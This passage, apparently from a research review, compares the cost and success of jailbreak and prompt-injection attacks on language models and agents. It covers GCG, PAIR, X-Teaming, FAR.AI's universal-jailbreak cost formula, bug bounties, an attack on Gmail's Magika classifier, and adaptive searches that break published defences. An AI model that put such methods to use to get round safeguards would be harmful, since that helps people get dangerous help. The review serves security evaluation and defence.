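| Random search over tokens | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

*Average share of requests on which each attack succeeded, from Boreiko and colleagues.*

GCG and random search recovered most of their success once adapted to the filter. A red team that tried only old GCG suffixes would have wrongly concluded that the filter worked almost perfectly. In a smaller test on Llama 2-7B, the filter still cut random search's success from 90% to 62% and raised the median compute per attack by about half.

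A stricter filter would stop more attacks, but it would also block more legitimate requests. When the limit let through only 95% of ordinary text, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2-7B. Even the lenient filter rejected 29% of the test requests after translation into German and 69% after translation into Finnish, because its reference text was mostly English.

Random search did far better than GCG without using gradients, but it had help from a handwritten template wrapped around each request, while GCG only added a suffix. The result shows that an attacker can do very well without gradients, but not that random guesses are better than guesses shortlisted using gradients. The count of operations also leaves out the work of writing the template. By that measure, a jailbreak copied from a website would appear to take no effort, as Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge.

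GCG beat PAIR in this study but lost to it in the one by Ehghaghi and colleagues. The most likely reason is the budget, since Boreiko and colleagues let GCG run for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates at each. The studies also used different target models and judges, and Boreiko and colleagues gave every target an extra safety instruction. The ranking can also depend on how steps are counted. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* deducts points for the steps an attack uses, and PAIR loses more than GCG because the paper counts each PAIR step as using more resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a GCG step as using more. These studies don't support a general ranking of the two methods, but they show that GCG needs a lot of computing to be competitive.

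### What prompt-based attacks cost on a commercial model

Those comparisons all used small open models. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a large collection of attacks on 20 models, including GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. For GPT-5.2, they also recorded how many tokens and model calls each attack used. Their toolkit includes GCG, but they ran only black-box attacks, so the results don't compare gradients with prompts. The results do provide a baseline for a gradient-based attack to beat.

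| Attack | How it works | Tokens used | Calls | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Randomly alters known jailbreaks | 9.44 million | 9,705 | 11% |
| DrAttack | Splits a request into parts | 6.75 million | 3,224 | 32% |
| Crescendo | Approaches the request gradually | 6.11 million | 1,161 | 32.5% |
| AutoDAN | Breeds new prompts from successful ones | 5.14 million | 9,406 | 2% |
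| X-Teaming | Several models plan and adapt a conversation | 1.6–3.3 million | not stated | 75.5% |
| In-context attack | Shows the model examples of compliance | under 0.2 million | not stated | 14% |
| Jailbroken | Uses handwritten templates | under 0.2 million | not stated | 7% |

*Selected results from Wang and colleagues.*

Attacks that used more tokens didn't reliably succeed more often. If each total covers the benchmark's 200 standard requests, GPTFuzzer used about 430,000 tokens per success and X-Teaming no more than 22,000. The in-context attack used about 7,000 or fewer, but it failed on 86% of the requests. An attacker who needs an answer to one particular question may therefore have to use X-Teaming, even though it takes more tokens per success than the in-context attack.

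The results also varied widely between models. Mousetrap, which buries a request in layers of logic, succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and none to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. X-Teaming succeeded on 47.5% of requests to Haiku, so a red team that tried only Mousetrap would have missed that vulnerability.

Prompt-based attacks are also much harder to filter. Wang and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-32B to measure the perplexity of prompts sent to GPT-5.2. X-Teaming's prompts scored about 15 and PAIR's about 24, while FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the characters, scored 412. Boreiko and colleagues used Llama 2-7B to score suffixes from random search, and the median was about 784,000 before they adapted the attack and 56,000 afterwards. The gap is enormous, although the two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable because Boreiko and colleagues used a different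 model and scored short stretches of text.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that automated attacks can be effective without gradients. Several methods were given the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The paper's own system, in which a model repeatedly rewrites prompts and keeps those that are effective or new, found 47 weaknesses, compared with 23 for an earlier automated method, 18 for templates and 12 for human experts. Equal queries don't mean equal cost, because an expert might think for ten minutes before sending a prompt, while an automated system needs computing to write and judge each one. The named comparisons also don't include GCG, a gradient-based attack.

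### Do gradient-based attacks transfer?

Outsiders who want to use gradients against a commercial model usually rely on an attack developed on open models that also works on the commercial one. Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that worked on 25 requests and several small open models at once, then tried it on 388 other requests to commercial models. It succeeded on 47.4% of them with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 1.8% with Claude 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8%, 8.0% and zero. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked raised the rates to 86.6%, 46.9% and 2.1%.

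Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes may have worked well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because the open model Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. A stand-in model therefore needs to resemble the target in the right way. More computing can also weaken the attack. In one experiment, the loss on the open models kept falling, but the suffix eventually became less effective on the commercial models because it had become too specialised to the open ones used in the search.

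Rewording the requests by hand helped more. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, leaving the suffix in place, and nearly all of them then worked. Red teams often test handwritten and gradient-based attacks separately, but an attacker can combine them.

Commercial models have changed a lot since 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested transfer more recently, using the open model Qwen3-8B as a stand-in for a closed one. Suffixes found by searching on another open model succeeded on only 15% of requests. Success rose over the first few search steps and then levelled off, so a longer search would probably not have helped much. They identify the model they searched on differently in two parts of the paper, so it is hard to judge how similar it was to Qwen3-8B.

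### A gradient-based attack on Gmail

Gradient-based attacks look more useful against a small classifier whose weights are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail checks attachments. Gmail used an open-source neural network called Magika to identify a file's type, then sent the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the file could go to a scanner that wasn't designed to find malware in PDFs.

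Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG to change bytes instead of tokens. When they ignored whether the file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then restricted the search to bytes they could change safely, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough for 90% success across seven common file types.

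With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts, and it arrived. They had also removed ".pdf" from the filename, because Gmail otherwise seemed to send the file straight to the PDF scanner. The gradient-based attack therefore succeeded as part of a longer chain that included the very simple trick of renaming a file. The 90% figure is for fooling Magika, and the researchers didn't measure how often the whole chain would work.

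Nasr and colleagues present this as a real case in which an attacker would have good reason to use gradients, because changing a few bytes to avoid a specialised malware scanner is much easier than disguising the malware. But they acknowledge that an attacker could instead try changes at random and keep the best. They don't report how much longer that would take.

A rough calculation suggests that an attack without gradients would be practical. Each of the 1,536 bytes has 255 other possible values, so there are about 390,000 ways to change one byte. Magika is small enough to run very quickly, so an attacker with a copy could test them all. Repeating this 13 times would take about five million tests. Gradients would save a lot of computing, but having an exact copy of Gmail's model mattered more than having its gradients.

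The study also tested what happens when the attacker has only a similar model. An attack developed on one substitute, trained from a different random starting point, succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with 90% on the original. Attackers could recover much of the difference by training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them.

Google then adopted a defence that scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, which adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. The defence is much weaker against an attacker who can test changes on the real system and so doesn't need a substitute. A red team checking the defence should therefore include trial and error on the real system as well as attacks developed on substitute models.

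### What could narrow the gap

Better stand-ins could make gradient-based attacks more useful against closed models. The Gmail study suggests that transfer works better when the attacker has several stand-ins that resemble the target. However, leading language models are too large to copy as closely as Google's small file classifier. None of these studies tested transfer to the leading models of late 2026, so neither the success rates from 2023 nor the 15% rate on Qwen3-8B shows whether such attacks work on them.

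AI agents are already reducing the skill needed to run attacks. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), a paper from the security company Dreadnode, describes an agent that accepts a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 attacks, runs them and writes a report. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout, about 85% of attacks succeeded without anyone writing code. Dreadnode says the agent cuts weeks of work to hours. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the saving is plausible because much of the work is setting up software and sorting results. The agent can also run attacks on image classifiers, and these attacks often use gradients. An attacker with such a tool would still have to pay for computing but might not need to understand the mathematics.

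Agents can also invent attacks. EvoSynth, one of the methods Wang and colleagues tested, has several agents write and improve attack programs instead of just rewording prompts. It succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 74% to Claude Haiku 4.5, using only the models' replies. Such methods could make gradients less attractive to attackers, since they work well without the weights. But agents could equally well improve the search inside GCG, where small design changes have already made a large difference.

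An attacker could also use reinforcement learning to train a model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it whenever the target complies. Training would be expensive, but the attacker could spread the cost over many prompts. Wang and colleagues mention reinforcement learning among the newer ways to generate attacks, but give no cost figures. If the trained model wrote fluent prompts, they would be harder to spot than GCG's suffixes.

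### When gradients are worth the cost

Gradient-based attacks probably aren't worth using for most outside attackers. GCG costs more than a template or a rewritten prompt and its output is easier to filter, so there is little reason to use it while those still work. When simple prompts fail, an adaptive attack such as X-Teaming is usually a better next step because it adjusts to the actual target's responses.

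Gradient-based attacks become more attractive when the attacker has the exact weights, the model is small, and the input doesn't need to be readable. All three were true of Magika. They may also be true of the filters that protect a chatbot, which are often much smaller than the chatbot. A long search can also be worthwhile if the attacker can reuse the result, as with a universal jailbreak.

Developers already have the weights, so they can also use gradients to look for weaknesses that their other tests would miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one of which had received extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A team that tested only with PAIR would have seen a safer model and missed its increased vulnerability to GCG. Attackers wouldn't necessarily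 exploit that weakness, since PAIR still worked more often and cost less.

After fixing the weaknesses that prompts reveal, a developer could therefore run a gradient-based search on the final model and any small filters around it. The search should adapt to the filters, because Boreiko and colleagues' results show how misleading old suffixes can be. It also needs a reasonable compute budget. Ten steps of GCG might find an obvious weakness, but failing after ten steps is very little evidence that a model is secure.

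## How can the cost of an attack be measured?

Attacks require money, time, skill and access, and attackers sometimes lose an account. thezvi's *GPT-5.6* quotes OpenAI's list of safeguards for that model, which includes account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement.

An attack can score low on one of these measures and high on another. GCG, for example, uses more computing than PAIR, but an attacker can run it where no provider is watching. No single unit measures both differences, so studies that measure different costs can rank the same attacks differently.

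### Computing and calls to the model

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations because the total doesn't depend on the speed of the attacker's hardware. They take the idea from older branches of computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the amount of computation an adversary needs to break it. A language model with N parameters takes about 2NL operations to process L tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 5 trillion operations to process 300 tokens.

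Counting operations allows very different attacks to be compared, but the sums of money can be tiny. In the researchers' experiments, ten steps of GCG took one to three minutes per request. If a graphics processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs at most five cents with GCG and half a cent or less with templates. The difference matters to a tester with thousands of requests, but it wouldn't deter an attacker who badly wanted one answer.

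*Beyond Attack Success Rate* counts calls to the target instead, because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum allowed. An immediate success scores 1, and a success that uses the whole allowance scores 0.8. PAIR's average score fell by exactly a fifth on all three models in the study, which means that every success incurred the full penalty.

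The weakness of this measure is that the penalty depends on each attack's own limit, which was 20 rounds for PAIR and 250 for GCG. PAIR can therefore receive the same penalty for 20 calls as GCG does for 250, though a provider would presumably find 250 more suspicious. The formula also penalises GCG for calls that no provider would see, because they go to a private copy of the model.

Dividing the average effort per request by the success rate gives the expected effort per success, whatever unit is used (*TRACE*, 2026). For example, an attack that costs 10 cents per request and works 2% of the time costs an average of $5 per success, while one that costs $1 per request and works half the time costs $2.

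### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe assembling 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a role-play. Another 21 support the request, for example by appealing to a false authority, and 17 disguise it by encoding the text or turning it into an image. The last six are follow-up messages to send after the model's first answer.

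The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't concentrate on the best one.

They wanted jailbreaks that would work reliably across a whole subject, so they prepared 72 harmful requests for each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Half were technical questions that would be dangerous to answer no matter who asked, and half had plainly harmful wording. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain (75%).

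Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model. Instead, the researchers first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it succeeded on at least four. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before they tested it on the full 72. They tested the four newest models in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Cost per jailbreak found | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert combinations |
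|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | over about $14,200 (estimated) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | over about $14,200 (estimated) | 0 |

*Results from Timm and colleagues. Costs are for random search, and each jailbreak is universal in at least one domain.*

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies that the whole random search cost only about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

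Expertise made a large difference. The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for random combinations. The expert relied on a few effective blocks, while the random combinations included many blocks that did nothing or made success less likely. The expert's jailbreaks were also much more likely to work in three or more domains.

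Both searches found the models weak in much the same places. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of a vulnerable model with a domain by average success rate, and the rankings from the two searches had a correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean the same order). They conclude that expertise helped exploit the same weaknesses more effectively but didn't reveal new ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 blocks, which left little opportunity to find a different kind of weakness. Still, the result suggests that a red team could use a random search, which needs few resources, to find a model's weakest domains, then have an expert find out how weak they are.

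The study probably undercounts jailbreaks. It counted an answer as a success only if three automated judges agreed that it was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. Measured against human labels on 600 answers, the judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes, including a third of those in biology. If the biology rate held for every jailbreak, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67% and wouldn't count as universal.

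This may help explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreaks in any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's combinations produced ten in the older Grok 4.3. The researchers also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were accurate, so a universal jailbreak in this study may help an attacker less than its success rate suggests.

### The Minimal Standard

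FAR.AI used the same building blocks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should reliably make a model give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use. They recommend separate filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and internal activity.

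Failing the standard is therefore more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that a model is vulnerable to attacks other developers have learned to stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and a pass covers only fixed combinations of known techniques.

### How FAR.AI calculates the cost

The simple averages spread the spending over every jailbreak found, but an attacker may need only one. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find the first. This attacker tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs a longer test on any that succeed on at least half. The expected cost is

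cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of combinations that pass the short test. The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per combination. V is the number of combinations in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so V / W is roughly how many the attacker must try. D corrects for near-identical jailbreaks.

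The longer test uses 103 requests because an attacker needs about that many to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. With 103 requests, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting the better one and a 5% chance of accepting the worse one.

Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the short test, and ten out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs 35 cents, and tries about 100 combinations. The expected cost is therefore $35, before any correction for duplicates. Using the longer test on every combination would cost $206. In FAR.AI's estimates, adding the short test cuts the cost of a chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 from $719 to $102.

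To calculate D, the researchers measure how similar each pair of jailbreaks is. They divide the number of blocks the two have in common by the number that appear in either, ignoring any block that every combination contains. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks have nothing in common, they count as ten and D is 1. If all ten are identical, they count as one and D is 10. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the effective number is

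10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

The 10 in the denominator comes from comparing each jailbreak with itself, and the 90 from comparing each with all the others. D is 10 divided by 1.8, or about 5.5, which raises the example's estimate from $35 to about $190.

This attacker tries combinations in random order, so they are just as likely to find one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. Timm and colleagues argue instead that a group of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of different ones. The correction makes more sense as a measure of how exposed the model is, because a developer might be able to block ten near-copies with a single fix.

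By this formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The ranking of domains depends more on the formula than the ranking of models does. FAR.AI's launch statement lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 by the simple average, but by the longer formula it is the most expensive of the four. The statement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, which doesn't fit the technical report, where random search found no universal jailbreak in biology.

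When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest of the four models to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar amounts changed much more than the ranking did. Gemini's median cost ranged from $285 to $979 as the number of requests in the short test varied from one to 30. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

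They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker without it would have to collect the building blocks, write software to combine them and find some way to judge the answers, and the formula doesn't include that work.

### What finding nothing shows

The formula gives an infinite cost when no jailbreak succeeds, because W is then zero. FAR.AI gets a finite figure by calculating how common successful jailbreaks could be even though the search found none.

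Suppose a red team makes 1,000 independent tries and all of them fail. If each try had probability p of success, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

If the attack's true success rate were higher than 0.3%, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of failing in all 1,000 tries. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to need at least about 333 tries per success. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries.

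The 333 tries are an average. Even if the rate were exactly 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 tries.

FAR.AI gets its $14,200 figure by putting this limit of three successes into the cost formula. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. Since the models don't all cost the same to query, it seems to be a shared cap rather than a separate estimate for each. We therefore can't use it to judge whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

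The bound applies only to the kind of attack the team sampled, and to an attacker who also searches at random. If 0.3% of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 successful jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker might find one in very few tries. The expert's 500 failed attempts on each of the strongest models make this less likely, but one person chose those attempts rather than sampling them at random, so the same calculation doesn't apply to them.

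The bound also doesn't cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching against a live model for every request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work especially well on the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, introduced an automated way to find universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

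For example, the security vendor Penligent says OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that testers reported, so these may not have worked on the version FAR.AI tested. But UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

A long search also exposes the attacker to detection, a risk the formula doesn't include. Testing 333 combinations on eight requests each would take 2,664 harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 led to a ban, the attacker would lose two or three accounts on average before finding a jailbreak. That might stop someone using an account in their own name, but it would have little effect on a thief with a supply of stolen keys.

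### Expert hours

UK AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. For the second, the work took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

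The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of harm and the attacker's access to the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's testing, Davies (2025) says a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

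Unlike FAR.AI's search, a measure based on expert hours reflects a person's ability to notice a half-successful answer and change course. UK AISI also counts a jailbreak as successful only if the jailbroken model answers almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

But we can't tell from an expert's hours how long anyone else would need. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but doesn't estimate how much longer. The 10-minute result also leaves out the time someone else spent discovering the weakness before it became public. If only one or two people attack each model, a lucky idea can make a well-defended model look weak.

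Hours of computing are no substitute for hours of expert work. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000. UK AISI's specialists still found some of their jailbreaks within hours. A developer can't assume that, after a large automated search, a skilled person would need a long time to find an attack.

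### Bounties

Some developers offer money for jailbreaks, which seems to give jailbreaks a market price. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

A bounty is the amount a developer will pay for a jailbreak, which may be far from what it costs to find one. If someone claims the bounty after an afternoon's work, the jailbreak was easy to find. If nobody claims it, the jailbreak may be very hard to find, or the people who could find it may have better uses for their time. OpenAI might have doubled its reward because jailbreaks had become harder to find or more valuable to it.

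The terms also affect what the payment is worth. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants had to find one prompt that would get answers to all five biological questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full $25,000, so an entrant with a one in ten chance of being first could expect $2,500 on average, apart from any smaller award for partial success. OpenAI's current programme is private, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. It therefore attracts researchers who accept those conditions, while a criminal might value the same jailbreak much more or much less.

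Paying a bounty also requires someone to decide whether the jailbreak is real, and that decision can be disputed. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. The company concluded that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The cost of jailbreaking a model can look much lower to someone who counts any forbidden answer than to someone who requires real uplift.

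### The cost of breaking an agent

The Adversarial Cost to Exploit (ACE) benchmark measures, in dollars, the cost of attacking an AI agent. Smith's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Costs $10.21 to Breach, 10x Harder Than Rivals* attributes it to the security firm Fabraix. In *ACE*, zachdotai (2026), one of the benchmark's makers, describes an automated attacker that keeps trying to breach an agent while the benchmark records the cost of the attacker's tokens.

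Fabraix tested six inexpensive models in identical agents. The average cost of a breach was $10.21 for Claude Haiku 4.5, $1.15 for GPT-5.4 Nano and less than $1 for each of the other four. These costs aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, because ACE is the cost of breaching one agent, while FAR.AI's figures are for a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain.

ACE uses an attacker that acts on its own, so it can include some of the trial and error that FAR.AI left out. But the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. A better one might breach Haiku for $1, and a price cut by the company supplying the attacker's model would make every agent look less secure. ACE also leaves out the work of building the attacker and the risk of detection. Fabraix sells security services, and zachdotai describes the benchmark as early work whose methods will change.

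ACE is meant to show when an attack is economically rational, but that also requires knowing what a breach is worth. Spending $10.21 to make a shop's chatbot say something rude is probably a waste of money, but $10.21 is very little to spend on breaching the same agent if it can issue refunds.

### Which cost matters

A red team should measure attacks by the resource its likely attackers have least of. Novices have little skill, so whether they can copy a published jailbreak matters more than how long an expert took to find it. Someone using stolen API keys doesn't pay for queries, so a dollar figure based on a provider's prices is almost irrelevant. A well-funded espionage group can afford both experts and computing, but it may abandon an attack that is likely to expose its operation.

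It therefore makes sense to keep separate records of money, expert time, access and the number of calls to the target. A team can combine them into a single figure later, but a reader who sees only "$58" can't work out how much skill or exposure the attack involved. The team should also record how long a jailbreak keeps working, which none of these measures capture. A jailbreak that costs $5,000 and lasts six months may be a better bargain for an attacker than one that costs $58 and stops working the next day.

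## Does passing cheap tests say anything about costly attacks?

A red team may find that a chatbot resists every false claim of permission, encoding and published jailbreak it tries. This result is evidence about costlier attacks only if systems that resist cheap attacks usually resist costly ones too. Several studies have run easy and hard tests on the same systems. Their results are a good reason to test beyond the likeliest attacks, although many of the attacks that the easy tests missed weren't very costly.

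### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used fixed collections of old attacks or automated searches that took no account of the defence. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

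One study of AI agents compared a fixed prompt injection with an automated search in which a model repeatedly rewrote the planted instructions. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
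| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a small model | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a small model | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

*Selected attack success rates from Nasr and colleagues.*

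The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A red team that relied on it would have rated all six set-ups equally secure, even though the search could break them in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

The median successful search took only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and it didn't need gradients. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient-based attack on only one of the 12 defences, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. They consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their paper therefore supports adaptive testing much more strongly than it supports using GCG.

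The attackers did have some help. Where a defence included a detector, they saw its confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product would normally hide. Knowing how MELON worked also helped. On one open model, the search beat it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

This supports one of the main arguments for restraint, that results obtained with special access may not carry over to a hosted product. Attacks that rely on a model's weights also often transfer poorly. But the search usually broke MELON without inside knowledge.

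The paper doesn't show that every defence fails. The researchers left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before reading any outside text, because most of the attacks could not have worked on those systems. Such systems can do only some of the tasks people want from agents. Stronger protection can also make an agent less useful. PIGuard resisted the search better than most defences, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

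Some later researchers require adaptive testing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every reported result comes from an attacker who knows the defence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends testing with both adaptive attacks and attacks that the developer kept out of training. A model trained on example attacks may learn to resist those examples without becoming much harder to attack in other ways.

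### One prompt or a conversation

A test can also miss weaknesses by stopping too soon. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 proprietary models for Cisco, which sells AI security tools. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. Across all 15 models, they also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could respond to the model's replies.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
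|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |

*Selected attack success rates from Conley and Chang.*

Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did equally badly on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok and 8% against Nova 2 Lite. A company comparing only their single-turn results would have had no reason to prefer either. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. Of those eight, five did worse on multi-turn attacks and three, all from the Nova family, did better.

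A low single-turn rate was still a fairly good sign that a model wouldn't do very badly in conversation, but it was a poor guide to whether the model's multi-turn rate would be 11% or 25%. All five Claude models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had single-turn rates below 5%, and none of the seven had a multi-turn rate above 25%. The two models that did worst in conversation failed 18% and 34% of single prompts.

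The exact gaps deserve some caution. The two tests used different prompts, so the subject matter may explain part of the difference, including the surprising results for Nova. Conley and Chang also chose many prompts because they were likely to work, and tested the models without the filters a product might add. Their general finding still fits Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models, in which multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025).

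The study also gives some support for fixing common failures first. Nova Lite failed almost two-thirds of single prompts, so its developer hardly needs elaborate conversations to find something to fix. Across the 15 models, one type of impersonation prompt succeeded 37.5% of the time. A team that spends a month on exotic attacks while leaving that weakness in place is probably making a mistake. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.4, because single prompts rarely work on it but conversations often do.

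In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li made a cleaner comparison by keeping the scenarios, attackers and scoring the same and changing only the number of rounds. Attacks on AI agents succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds, so a tester who stopped after the first round would have missed most of the successful attacks. Much of the increase might come from persistence alone, since an attack with a 1% chance of success per round would succeed at least once in 15 independent rounds about 14% of the time.

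The result of even an adaptive test depends on which attacker is used. When Jain and colleagues combined the results of three attacker models, they had up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of the three found alone. A system that withstands one adaptive attacker may therefore be vulnerable to another.

### Old disguises and new wording

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared four families of automated attack on Anthropic's models using 7,826 harmful requests. It first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

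| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
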